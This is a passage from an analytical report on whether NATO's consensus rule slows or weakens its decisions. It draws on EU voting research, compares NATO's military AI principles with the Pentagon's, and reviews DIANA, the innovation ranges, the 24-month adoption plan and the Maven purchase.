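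Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, found that among 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, those subject to majority voting passed faster than those requiring unanimity. This suggests that majority voting had a practical effect. The hazard rate for majority-voting proposals, meaning the rate at which those still pending were adopted, was about 30% higher after three weeks, 70% higher after three months and 125% higher after a year. The difference was much larger for directives, reaching 400% in the first two years of the period. The advantage of majority voting grew as proposals aged, whereas in Schulz and König's plot for the 1980s and 1990s it disappeared within a year.

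Golub and Ovádek compare majority voting to a nuclear deterrent, which is most effective when nobody has to use it. A government that can be outvoted will settle early, and the record then shows a consensus. In May 1975, for example, Ireland was the only country opposing lower import duties on several kinds of fish, and a senior Commission official wrote that the prospect of a vote "served to expedite agreement".

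The archives show that the Council adopted the measure in June under a different treaty article, which required unanimity, and that Ireland got higher duties on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed. Between 1973 and 1976, the Commission based 21 farm tariff proposals on the majority article, and the Council moved 19 of them to the unanimity article. So governments sometimes bargained over the voting rule as well as the law, which makes it harder to treat the rule as an independent cause of delay.

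### No effect after 2004

Using more recent data, Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022) reached a different result in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*. They studied 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019 and found that after 2004 the voting rule made no difference to how long a directive took. Adding ten countries in 2004 did not significantly slow adoption either, and the 1995 enlargement was the only one in the period that did.

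Both researchers work at state institutes in Moscow, and Russia has an interest in whether the EU keeps its vetoes, but their statistical method is standard. Their later study, *The Impact of Renunciation of Consensus on the Speed of Legislative Process* (2025), is more informative because it also records how the Council actually decided. It covers 2,546 directives and regulations from 1994 to 2019 and separates three situations:

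- The treaty required unanimity.
- A majority would have been enough, but ministers reached a consensus anyway.
- A majority was enough, and ministers voted.

For laws on which Parliament only gave an opinion, compulsory unanimity was substantially slower than consensus or a vote, which did not differ meaningfully in speed. For laws that Parliament also had to approve, consensus was faster than a vote. Ministers probably reach consensus quickly on texts that few of them dislike and vote after arguing for a long time, so the faster consensus decisions do not show that seeking consensus saves time.

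Decisions came sooner when a majority vote was possible, even if nobody called one, which fits the idea that the vote acts as a deterrent. NATO's allies negotiate without that possibility, so NATO's decisions most resemble those made under compulsory unanimity.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | What it followed | What the data leave out | Majority voting compared with unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
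| Golub (1999) | 1,141 directives, 1974–95 | Proposals that the Commission withdrew | 74% less time until 1979, then 13% less |
| Schulz and König | 5,183 proposals of all binding types, 1984–94 | Proposals made before 1984 | 79% less time |
| Golub and Ovádek | 1,616 proposals, 1973–76 | Routine proposals based on earlier laws | Hazard rate 30% higher at three weeks, 125% higher at a year |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov | 1,124 directives, 1990–2019 | Proposals that never passed | No effect after 2004 |

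The studies disagree partly because of the subjects the laws covered. Governments kept their vetoes on the matters they found most sensitive, so laws under unanimity would probably have been slow under any rule. A 1984 proposal on exemptions from value-added tax took 3,626 days, almost ten years. Tax laws require unanimity, but governments also disagree about tax. Schulz and König controlled for four broad policy areas, and Golub's 1999 model did not control for policy area, so some of the delay attributed to the veto in both studies may have come from the subject.

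The missing proposals bias the results the other way. A veto does the most damage when it kills a proposal, but a killed proposal never appears in a list of adopted laws. Kaveshnikov and Domanov's sample of adopted laws therefore has the same weakness as the average in the invented example above. Golub's 1999 sample includes pending proposals but not the 121 that the Commission withdrew, some of which may have had no chance of passing because of a veto.

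The effect may also have shrunk, because ministers now seek consensus on many laws that a majority could pass, which makes those laws more like the ones that need unanimity. And failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none, particularly if few directives still needed unanimity after 2004.

Studies differ on what else affects the speed of decisions. *Time is of the essence*, an article on laws that the Council and Parliament pass together, lists several factors that earlier research had linked to the length of negotiations, including disagreement between the institutions and the size of Tsebelis's winset.

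My reading of this evidence would be a moderate one, if a report could have a reading: majority

 voting has probably speeded up EU laws, but by less than the largest estimates suggest.

### Internet standards and commercial stakes

EU laws bind governments, whereas most NATO standards are optional technical texts. The closest study of such texts is *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) by the economist Timothy Simcoe. It examines the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Its engineers work towards "rough consensus" instead of voting, and the chair of a group can declare that consensus even if a few people still object.

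The IETF took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a business. Simcoe compared these standards with IETF documents that only give information. Both pass through the same organisation, so busier engineers or more complex technology should have delayed both. Simcoe traced the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would gain from them, which grew as more participants came from companies.

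Even in the IETF, where no single participant has a veto, consensus can become slow when enough money depends on the outcome. For military AI, the texts hardest to agree on would be those that favour one supplier's product, such as a common test method. A rule on how to label test data would probably pass more easily.

### From EU laws to NATO standards

None of this research covers defence. EU foreign and security policy lies outside ordinary lawmaking, and Golub notes that it produced none of the directives in the 1999 data. Governments may defend their freedom of action more stubbornly over weapons than over ordinary products, which would make the veto a bigger obstacle in NATO. But an ally has less reason to block a NATO standard than an EU government has to block a directive, because only the ally can decline to apply what is agreed.

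The studies also measure only the time from the Commission's finished proposal to the Council's decision, which leaves out the drafting. In NATO, the allies' own experts do the drafting, and it can take most of the total time.

The 5G standard took 24 months, of which at most nine and a half came after the drafting stage that NATO described in April 2025. If unanimity made that last part 4.8 times as long, majority voting would have cut it to two months and the whole project to about 16 and a half. If majority voting saved only 13% of that time, as in Golub's later period, the project would have finished about five weeks sooner. Even the larger saving is probably an overestimate, because each ally would still have had to study the text before ratifying it.

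The findings on enlargement are more reassuring for an alliance of 32. Golub's 1999 study found that the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal did not slow EU decisions, and the 2007 study found that enlargement was associated with faster ones. This fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players.

### What NATO's records could show

NATO uses the same rule for every standard, so its records could not supply the comparison between unanimity and majority voting that the EU's do. They could show how much time objections take. For each draft, including those that NATO abandoned, a researcher would need:

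1. the dates of the proposal, the first full draft, the start of ratification and the promulgation or cancellation;
2. the date of each ally's reply, with the ally's name removed;
3. the date of any objection, and of the agreement that settled it;
4. the subject, the type of document and whether the text came from a civilian standard.

If objections held up 2% of drafts for a year each, they would delay the average draft by about a week. At 30%, the average delay would be more than three and a half months, and critics of the veto would have a strong case. Researchers could also compare successive drafts to look for concessions that a working group made to avoid an objection.

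NATO also dropped one of the approval points for STANAGs in 2018, which makes a comparison possible. If standards started after the change took less time than similar ones from before it, the difference would be the first direct measure of how much time one extra chance to object adds.

There should be enough data to study NATO, which had nearly as many standards and related documents in force in 2020 as there are directives in Kaveshnikov and Domanov's first study. Michal Ovádek's web page *Legislative Output of the European Union* automatically collects the number and timing of EU laws from a public database. NATO could publish the dates of its unclassified standards in the same way without revealing which ally objected to what.

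## Does unanimity weaken what is agreed?

The studies of voting rules measured how long the EU took to pass laws, but not how much those laws required. An alliance that has to satisfy every member could still agree quickly if its texts required little of anyone. NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI are a good place to look for this effect. All 30 allies of the time accepted them in October 2021, 20 months after the Pentagon adopted a similar list by itself.

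### What the six principles require

The allies promised that the AI they develop or consider using will comply with the principles throughout its life. NATO's wording is brief, and applying it to software that picks out vehicles in drone video helps clarify it.

Lawfulness means developing and using AI in line with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, "as applicable". An army would breach it by attacking whatever the software marked without taking the precautions that the law of armed conflict requires. "As applicable" matters because allies have different obligations. The European allies are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, while the United States and Canada are not. National courts and military lawyers would have to judge a breach.

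The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. It would be breached if the software mistook an ambulance for an army lorry and nobody could say which officer was responsible for the strike. But if one ally let an officer spend only four seconds on each detection and another insisted on a second analyst, both could claim that their level of care was appropriate, and the allies named nobody to decide between them.

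Explainability and traceability require AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". A team that kept no record of where its training images came from would probably be in breach. It is less clear whether the drone's pilot, the commander or an engineer has to understand the software. Checks can take place "at either a NATO and/or national level", so an ally may check its own software and never show NATO the results.

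Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles. Each application needs explicit, well-defined uses, and somebody must test its safety, security and robustness in those uses for as long as it is in service. An army that approved the software for finding vehicles and then used it to find people without new tests would breach this principle. But the allies set no pass mark, so one of them could decide that finding 60% of the vehicles was good enough. Certification may again follow NATO "and/or" national procedures.

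Governability means that people can notice when a system does something unintended and can act, for instance by switching it off. A system that nobody could stop would breach this principle, but the allies did not settle how quickly somebody must be able to step in, or what counts as "appropriate human-machine interaction".

Bias mitigation requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias, which is a duty to try. A team that trained the software mostly on Western lorries and ignored the problem would be in breach, but a team that added a few hundred pictures of other lorries might not be, even if the software still did badly on them.

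In 2022 NATO asked the people who run its own AI projects to assess themselves against the principles from time to time. People who run national projects have no such duty, and the published texts contain no penalties for anyone.

These gaps drew criticism almost at once. In *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaushik (2021) wrote that terms such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explaining, and that the strategy did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. Kaushik also noted that NATO had published only a summary. The full strategy may define some of these terms.

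### The American list of 2020

The Pentagon's five principles came out of a 15-month study by the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers. Their wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) is so close to NATO's that NATO's drafters must have worked from it or something very similar.

| NATO, 2021 | Pentagon, 2020 | What NATO added | What NATO dropped or softened |
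|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No counterpart | The whole principle | |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | "Clear" responsibility, and accountability as its purpose | Whose responsibility it is (the Pentagon named its own personnel) |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | Verification, assessment and validation | "Auditable" methods, documentation, and staff who understand the technology |
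| Reliability | Reliable | Certification | "Effectiveness", where NATO has "robustness" |
| Governability | Governable | Human-machine interaction, and use as well as design | Deactivation, now one example of a possible step |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | Bias in data sets and in use | Nothing of substance |

The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which Kaushik criticised, is word for word the Pentagon's, and so is the idea of an "appropriate" understanding. The American list uses "appropriate" twice. NATO's uses "appropriate" or "appropriately" three times, adds "as applicable", and twice leaves open whether NATO or the ally does the checking. But those two passages, on validation and certification, have no close American counterpart, so the allies were vague there about something the Pentagon had left out.

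NATO's text is weaker than the Pentagon's in a few places. It drops the word "auditable", which describes methods that an outsider can inspect. The Pentagon promised that people would be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, while NATO's allies need only be able to take "steps, such as" those. A team that could restrict its software to a smaller area but not turn it off might argue that it complied. NATO's text also leaves out the Pentagon's reference to personnel, but that has a simpler explanation, since NATO could hardly assign duties inside 30 separate chains of command.

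The Pentagon had already softened its advisers' text without any foreign government to satisfy. In its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board recommended that people remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The Pentagon left out the outcomes. The board wrote that the Pentagon should "avoid" unintended bias, and the Pentagon promised to "minimize" it. The board also wanted "human or automated" ways of disengaging a system, so that it could shut down even if nobody was watching, but the Pentagon did not mention the automated kind. The Pentagon also strengthened the text by changing "should" to "will" and by no longer limiting the principle on bias to cases where people might come to harm.

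This looks like what happens when an institution edits advisers' work on a rule that only the institution has to follow. The same government's later AI Action Plan was also vague. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* points out that the plan called for military systems to remain "secure and reliable" but did not define those terms.

The American list omits autonomous weapons too, but the Pentagon had covered them in a separate directive since 2012, so it had less need to mention them. NATO has not published an equivalent directive, and its omission looks more like a way to avoid a subject on which allies disagree.

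The comparison shows that the vaguest phrases came from one government. The 30 governments started from that already loose text, so the comparison cannot show what they would have written from scratch. Unanimity could explain the smaller losses, on audits and deactivation, but no drafts are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether an ally asked for either change or the drafters simply shortened the text.

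### How EU governments get the last few votes

George Tsebelis, whose theory of veto players predicts when a group can agree, has also studied how negotiators settle the wording. *Bridging Qualified Majority and Unanimity Decision-Making in the EU* (Tsebelis, 2013) describes a common routine in which they first find a text that a qualified majority supports, then make the smallest changes that will remove the remaining objections.

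If most allies want armed forces to keep AI logs for 12 months and one wants two months, the alliance can deal with the objection in three ways.

- They could compromise on a figure in between, say six months.
- They could compensate the objector, who accepts 12 months in return for a favour on something else.
- They could remove the point of disagreement, by agreeing to keep logs "for an appropriate period" or by exempting the systems that the objector cares about.

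With the third method, everyone can sign and carry on as before. Tsebelis argues that EU governments use it a lot.

The Fiscal Compact, a European treaty on budget discipline, is a clear example because six successive drafts became public in the winter of 2011–12. The treaty limits a country's structural deficit, the part not caused by the ups and downs of the economy, to 0.5% of GDP. The first two drafts required countries to write this limit into their constitutions or laws of equivalent standing, which would have forced Ireland and Denmark to hold referendums. The later drafts asked for provisions of binding force and permanent character, "preferably constitutional". The 0.5% limit stayed the same, but each government could now choose its own legal means. Italy also got the word "debt" removed from an article on countries that broke the rules, which narrowed the article's scope.

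Kreilinger (2012) compared drafts of the treaty and found that the governments tightened some provisions while weakening others. They also agreed that the treaty would take effect once 12 euro countries had ratified it, so it did not need universal ratification. Earlier drafts had set the number at nine and at 15. Britain and the Czech Republic refused to sign, so only 25 of 27 governments accepted even this looser text.

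Tsebelis would have liked to measure how common the third method is by comparing drafts of EU foreign-policy decisions, but these are secret, so he used seven EU laws proposed in the 1990s. For three of them, on laying hens, beef and milk, ministers could accept the Commission's proposal by qualified majority but could change it only unanimously. For the other four, the voting rule was the same whether ministers accepted the proposal or changed it, and for three of those four it was a qualified majority.

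Tsebelis treated each provision as a statement that, under certain conditions, the EU will pursue certain goals by certain means from a certain date. A change loosened the provision if it added conditions, removed goals or means, or postponed the date. The Commission's milk proposal, for example, set ceilings on payments per hectare for 2000, 2001 and 2002 onwards, and defined "permanent pasture". Ministers kept only the highest ceiling, applied it from 2005 and deleted the definition.

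When changes needed unanimity, 52% of the significant amendments loosened the law, compared with 40% under the other procedure. Ministers often loosen texts under either procedure, and unanimity seems to make this somewhat more common.

The second finding is only suggestive. It rests on 248 amendments and leaves out another 35 that the ministers ignored completely. There is a reason to exclude those 35, since they don't show how ministers rewrote a text. But if they are counted as amendments that did not loosen anything, the shares become 42% and 38%, a gap that could easily be chance. The finding comes from only seven laws, and all three in the unanimity group concern farming. Tsebelis also doubted that the method would be equally common in defence.

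Tsebelis's test gives mixed results for NATO's principles if the Pentagon's list is treated as a first draft. The allies added a condition ("as applicable") and a goal (lawfulness). They dropped two means, audits and documentation, and added two others, validation and certification. Neither list sets a deadline.

### What a loose baseline is good for

Defenders of consensus can reply that a loose text everybody accepts is worth having. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a survey for a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in August 2021, two months before NATO agreed its principles, the United States was the only country that had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. France had published detailed views, while those of Germany and the Netherlands were still at an early stage. Smaller allies may have been waiting for NATO before writing anything,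 so without a loose text many allies would probably have had none.

A common list also gives companies a shared vocabulary. Stanley-Lockman describes how Airbus engineers on a European combat aircraft project, who had no military framework to follow, tried a civilian EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They judged cyber security and operator training to be of relatively little ethical importance, though the Pentagon would probably have disagreed about both. NATO's principles have since spread beyond the alliance, and the German Marshall Fund notes that an EU white paper on AI in defence refers to them.

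The benefit is limited because a company can organize its paperwork under the same six headings for every customer but still has to ask each ministry what "appropriate" means.

Allies with stricter rules also do not have to give them up. NATO calls the principles a baseline, notes that some allies already have their own, and states that the new ones do not override existing obligations. This is an advantage over a rule that sets a ceiling. Keeping stricter rules helps less in a joint operation, where a strict ally may receive detections from software that a more relaxed ally approved. Stanley-Lockman warns that such differences could make allies unwilling to share risks or unable to operate together. Denis Mercier, a French general who headed Allied Command Transformation, raised the same worry in 2018. The baseline is also so low that it would be hard to show that the change in American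 policy since 2025 has breached it.

The remaining argument is that allies can tighten a loose text later. They had an obvious opportunity in July 2024, when they revised the strategy 33 months after agreeing it. In the revised version, NATO lists the six principles by name and does not reword any of them, even where the allies had identified new problems:

| Problem that the allies noted in 2024 | Existing principle | Change to its wording |
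|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models can do many different tasks | Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" | None |
| It is unclear who is accountable when people and machines work as a team | Responsibility requires "clear human responsibility" | None |

The allies did more to help apply the principles than to change them. They wrote that test centres need to be able to determine whether an AI application complies. They also asked for assessment templates, which could tighten the principles by turning "appropriate" into specific questions that can be answered. But these were still plans in 2024, and a laboratory cannot test for appropriate care until somebody defines it. The 2024 text neither repeats nor withdraws a 2021 promise that NATO would assess the risks before deploying AI itself.

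The evidence so far weakly supports the claim that loose texts become stricter over time, but the allies did not use the revision to weaken the principles.

### Comparing texts made under different rules

The EU's AI Act, with its binding duties, is much more demanding than NATO's principles, but it is a poor test of the voting rule because it is a law about civilian products. A useful test would compare texts on the same subject and of the same legal type. For each provision, a researcher could record:

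1. who has the duty, if the text names anyone;
2. whether that person must, should or may act;
3. whether there is a number or a test that would reveal a breach;
4. who checks, and whether that body is independent;
5. what happens after a breach.

Successive drafts of NATO's principles on military AI would be better evidence than the allies' national principles, which would be the easiest texts to collect but may copy NATO's if written after 2021. NATO presumably still has the drafts and could release them with the names of the objecting allies removed. Researchers would also need this to study NATO's speed. If the text became less precise each time an ally objected, unanimity would be the likely cause. If the first draft was as vague as the final one, the drafters may have copied the Pentagon's principles, or they may have foreseen the objections and avoided them.

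EU law could help to separate those explanations, because drafters there know which voting rule will apply. *Muddying the Waters*, by Yordanova, Ershova and Khokhlova, studies how precise EU legislation was between 2009 and 2024. It finds that legislators choose vague wording because of disagreement within and between the institutions, and because public attention makes governments want more flexible rules. Both can happen under majority voting. Adding the voting rule to these data would show whether unanimity makes texts vaguer when governments disagree to the same extent. Police cooperation would be a good field for this, since the Lisbon Treaty replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting for much of it in December 2009, but a researcher would also need laws from before that date.

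## Are agreed standards put to use? DIANA, testing and the 24-month plan

A start-up could write software that finds vehicles in drone video, follow all six of NATO's AI principles, and still never sell it to an army. Somebody has to test the software, a defence ministry has to buy it, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Since 2021 NATO has set up several schemes to speed up these steps. The best known is DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which gives start-ups grants, advice and access to laboratories.

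### How allies run and pay for DIANA

NATO's leaders agreed to launch DIANA in June 2021. All 32 allies belong to it. Unlike the NATO Innovation Fund, it takes no shares in the companies it supports. Each ally has one seat on DIANA's board, which reports to the North Atlantic Council, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). The board sets priorities, and staff in London, Tallinn and Halifax, Canada, run the programme.

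Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022, its board first met that October, and it opened its first three challenges in June 2023. The allies took ten months to agree on how DIANA would work and another 14 to get it running.

The allies share DIANA's costs by the same formula as NATO's common budgets. DIANA spent €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million the year before, and asked the allies for €50 million for 2025. Some paid late, and at the end of 2024 they still owed about €7.4 million for the 2023 and 2024 budgets, roughly what DIANA paid out that year in entry grants. These figures come from the alliance's own auditors, in the *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025).

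The handling of that report is one example of how short a silence procedure can be. The auditors signed it on 26 August 2025, and a budget committee then considered it. On 20 November Secretary General Mark Rutte sent it to the Council, suggested that it needed no further discussion, and gave ambassadors until 15:30 on 28 November to object. Nobody objected, and the final silence procedure took eight of the 94 days between the auditors' signature and the deadline.

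### Choosing problems and companies

DIANA publishes military problems and asks companies to propose solutions. Under its charter, staff should run a challenge only if several allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results. The call for the 2027 cohort opened on 1 June 2026 and closed on 3 July. Its six challenges included the autonomy of uncrewed systems and cheaper ways to counter air attacks. The companies DIANA chooses will start in January 2027.

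Applicants need a technology at level 4 or above on the usual nine-level readiness scale, meaning it works in a laboratory. According to NATO DIANA's website, evaluators score a short proposal on its technical merits, then a longer one that also covers military and commercial value, and finally question the company in an online panel. Successful companies receive €100,000 and take part in a six-month programme. A few then receive up to €300,000 more to demonstrate their product and find a buyer.

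DIANA has grown quickly, from 44 companies in its first cohort to 73 in 2025 and 150 in 2026. Ten of the first 44 (23%) went on to the second stage. In September 2026, NATO DIANA (2026) announced that 15 of the 150 (10%) had done so.

DIANA can also move faster. In April 2026 it asked companies for AI tools to help NATO's planners with simulations, wargames and targeting, and gave them about two weeks to apply, according to NATO DIANA. This was one of its new "dynamic challenges", which it uses to find mature products for urgent needs without the six-month programme.

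It is harder to find out how many products armed forces have adopted. As the 2026 programme started, NATO DIANA said that more than 25 companies had seen their technologies "adopted by nations or tested in operational environments". That is a little over a fifth of the 117 companies in the first two cohorts, but the figure includes trials as well as purchases, so the share that found a buyer could be much smaller. One clear success is Lobster Robotics, which won a Dutch defence ministry contract for its autonomous undersea vehicles after going through DIANA, according to the defence trade show DSEI. James Appathurai, DIANA's interim managing director, told DSEI that getting companies to contracts faster would be one measure of success.

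Technologies often go no further than trials. Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* reports that Tom McSorley, DIANA's general counsel, warned start-ups that some companies had spent a lot of money on "demonstrations that don't lead anywhere".

### Testing without a common pass mark

DIANA's network has more than 200 test centres. Most are existing university or research laboratories that applied through their national defence ministries. A company can get extra money from DIANA to test its product. The two list the planned tests in an annex to the funding agreement, and the company then carries them out and reports the results.

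DIANA does not seem to publish a common test method or pass mark that would let an ally compare rival products. Two start-ups with competing software for finding vehicles could therefore test it at different centres, on different images, and both report success. DIANA supports testing but doesn't set standards, although its centres could apply a standard if NATO agreed on one.

Allies relying on these results would also want to know that someone had checked them. DIANA spent about €1 million on testing grants in 2024 and required companies to provide proof of payment for the tests. The auditors found that the companies had sent DIANA only their own invoices, and none from the test centres. DIANA replied that it accepted these if the company had also submitted a satisfactory test report, but agreed to follow its own procedure more closely. The finding concerns proof of payment, and the auditors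 did not say that any test was faulty.

DIANA can still help existing standards spread. On 30 October 2026 it signed a memorandum with Ukraine, its first with a country outside the alliance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine expects the agreement to help Ukrainian developers understand NATO's standards better (*Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation*, 2026).

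### Twenty-four months, in general

NATO's leaders endorsed a broader programme at their summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025. In NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), the allies set three aims for new technological products:

- adoption within 24 months, counted from when an ally identifies a need to when its forces have bought the product and begun to integrate it;
- testing and validation (TEVV), together with integration work, within 12 months of finding possible solutions;
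- market research within three months.

If a ministry spent three months on market research and 12 on testing, it would have nine left to find the money, sign a contract, receive the product and start training people. Most ministries would probably have to do some of this during the testing.

The allies attached the words "in general" to all three aims and added in a footnote that the 24 months may vary with the product and its maturity. Some news coverage missed this. *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration* (2026), published by the military communications association AFCEA, described the 24 months as a limit. The allies also did not define when an ally has identified a need, so a ministry could make itself look faster by counting from a later date.

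A NATO official defended the 24-month target in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. The official said governments can buy off-the-shelf commercial products in six to nine months, while quantum technologies will probably take longer than 24 months. The official also said the target came from "empirical data", which NATO does not seem to have published.

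Two years is long compared with the pace of product development in the war in Ukraine. Davies, in *NATO summit*, quotes Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, as saying that Russia had cut its product development cycle to as little as two to 12 weeks. Even at 12 weeks, Russia could complete more than eight cycles in 24 months. The comparison is harsh, because an army can keep updating a drone it has already adopted, so the 24 months matter most for products it does not yet have.

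Most of what the allies promised is optional or leaves the decision to each of them:

| Measure | What the allies agreed | What each ally still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 24 months | A shared aim | Which products count, and how to reach the aim |
| Market research | To cut it to about three months | Whether to share the results |
| Joint buying | A partnership in which members could buy from one another's competitions without holding a new one | Whether to join |
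| Certification | To recognise one another's certificates sooner | Whether to recognise any |
| Money | To set aside "adequate resources" | How much that is |

The measure in the third row could make some standards less necessary. If the Netherlands had compared five kinds of drone software and chosen one, Denmark could buy the same software without repeating the competition. Denmark would rely on the Dutch judgement, so the two countries would not need to agree on a common test first.

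NATO has carried out some of the plan. NCIA's *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum* (2026) reports that NATO's communications agency and its procurement agency held the first forum for allied buyers exactly a year after the summit. Earlier that month, Claudio Palestini, who heads technology adoption at NATO's headquarters, told AFCEA's conference that NATO sometimes awards a contract and then realises that the requirements behind it may be obsolete. Even a product search that began at the summit will not reach the 24-month mark until June 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the plan has met its main aim.

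### Five ranges and a badge

The day before the leaders endorsed the plan, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to set up NATO Innovation Ranges, where companies can test products in realistic military conditions (Finland's Ministry of Defence's *Finland prepared to host NATO Innovation Range* (2025)). There are five ranges because Finland and Sweden share one.

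| Host | Subject | Position in late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Uncrewed systems and defence against drones | In use |
| Estonia | Cyber security | In use |
| Finland and Sweden | Communication networks | In use |
| Netherlands | Operations in shallow water | Expected to be ready within four months |
| Italy | Underwater systems | Under construction |

The last column comes from Shephard Media's *All of NATO's innovation ranges may be operational this year*. Each host decides which companies may take part. Latvia, the furthest ahead, planned five rounds of testing in 2026. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, attended the first round in March. Finland held an event in December 2025 and another in June 2026, which included AI and autonomous systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* (2026).

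The ranges come closer to setting standards than DIANA does. A senior NATO official explained in UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* how Latvia's range developed its test method. NATO took a civilian standard for testing defences against drones, written by the European standards body CENELEC, and worked out with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia which parts suited military use. The official expected the result to be less than a full standard and "a bit more flexible", so that it could change with the technology. Observers from another range should attend each product test to keep the methods consistent.

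Products that do well can earn a NATO Innovation Badge. The official said a badge is an assurance from a trusted party that a system performs as described, not a certificate. The governance rules needed the allies' agreement, which NATO hoped to get over the summer of 2026. It planned to award the first badges after the September tests.

A badge, like a written standard, can become outdated as products change. It covers only the exact configuration that the range tested, so a significant change requires a new test. Latvia's test rounds are about two months apart, so a company that updated its software every two weeks would be about four versions ahead by the next round. In May the allies were still negotiating how much a company could change a product without losing its badge. If the limit is too strict, companies will put off improvements to keep their badges, and if it is too lax, badges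 will stay on products that have changed significantly since testing.

For AI software, the allies could use test results to decide whether an updated product must return to the range. The company could rerun the same image test after each update, and send the product back only if the software missed more vehicles than before. This would be cheap, but the images would have to stay secret, because a company that knew them could train its software on them.

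A badge does not oblige anyone to buy a product. Each ally kept control of its own procurement, and a ministry could ask for its own tests even if a product had a badge. The Atlantic Council wanted the allies to align their standards and procurement rules because a test at a range does not by itself lead to a purchase.

### A catalogue and factories for hire

NATO first tried to connect testing with buying on a large scale in its work on defences against drones. Governments normally harmonise their requirements before buying a common product, which can take long negotiations. NATO's communications agency instead described nine typical uses, such as defending a border or a single building, and asked companies to show which uses their products could serve.

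The marketplace opened in early November 2026 (Cazalet, *Procurement in one day*, 2026). Its catalogue has 16 lots from five suppliers. Alta Ares, a French company founded in 2024, won six of them, more than Northrop Grumman or any other supplier. But no government had placed an order by 27 November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026). Three weeks is too short to call this a failure. Orders over the next year will be better evidence of whether a shared catalogue speeds up buying.

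The allies also agreed on an Innovation Scale-Up Package at their Ankara summit in July 2026. It deals with companies that have a working product but cannot make enough of it. As published by NATO, the package has three parts:

1. NATO tells companies what the allies need. Its first public list has five areas: large land formations, air and missile defence, long-range strikes, medical evacuation and logistics.
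2. The allies call on banks, pension funds and other investors to put more money into defence technology.
3. A new platform called the NATO Engine puts companies without factories in touch with manufacturers that have spare capacity.

The package calls for investors to increase their share significantly within three years. It sets no comparable figure or date for governments, apart from repeating the 24-month aim. Governments will "aim to grow" the proportion of new technology that their forces adopt, and "may" take several listed steps to attract private capital. They also promised to link innovation programmes to contracts chosen in advance. If they do, this could matter more than the rest, because a start-up would know before a trial how a ministry could buy its product afterwards.

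The NATO Engine began a pilot in July 2026. Manufacturers join voluntarily, and NATO takes no part in the contracts they sign with other companies. The pilot adds no technical standard, although manufacturers that make parts for customers in several countries will have a practical reason to want one.

### Maven arrives before the standard

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System was much faster. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, was developed from a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It combines satellite images, reports and other data on a shared screen, and uses AI to help staff identify targets and plan operations. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase for Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025. NATO said it took six months to go from setting out the requirement to buying the system, and called it one of the fastest purchases in its history.

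In June 2026 Raffaele Rotella of the communications agency told AFCEA's conference that Maven was an exceptional example of fast adoption. Rotella said the alliance was adopting AI in general faster than many people assumed, "but not yet fast enough".

NATO's headquarters received Maven before NATO had published any standard for certifying AI, although such a standard would have bound those headquarters. NATO may have checked Maven against the six principles internally, perhaps with its unpublished toolkit, but it does not seem to have published its method.

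The purchase was quick partly because one organisation was buying for itself, so the allies did not have to adopt Maven in their own forces. They also did not have to agree on a specification for a new system, because the American armed forces already used Maven. NATO's 5G standard similarly built on work that others had already done.

A shared product can then partly serve as a standard. If a Dutch unit's software finds a vehicle and the unit wants NATO's headquarters to see it, the software has to send the position, time and confidence score in a format that Maven accepts. Its developers, and those in other countries, will use that format whether or not a STANAG requires it. This fits Farrell and Saloner's model of market leadership well, since NATO's headquarters commits first and everyone who wants to connect to it follows.

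This may already be happening with drones. The NATO official told UK Defence Journal that an internal innovation challenge had produced a promising way to send data about local drone incursions into a "Maven-type" command system. But officials had not settled whether to process such data locally or at a higher command, or where NATO's responsibility ended and a country's began. Software cannot settle those questions, but its design can make one answer much easier than another.

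Maven is a poor substitute for a standard in two other ways. A detector's compatibility with Maven shows little about its quality, because a badly trained detector can send its mistakes in the right format. Palantir also controls the product and can change it whenever its contract allows, whereas a committee of the 32 allies can stop a change to a STANAG. After some years, NATO would find it expensive to leave. The allies could keep the speed and reduce the risk by publishing the data format and adopting it as a STANAG, while still buying the software from whichever company makes it best.

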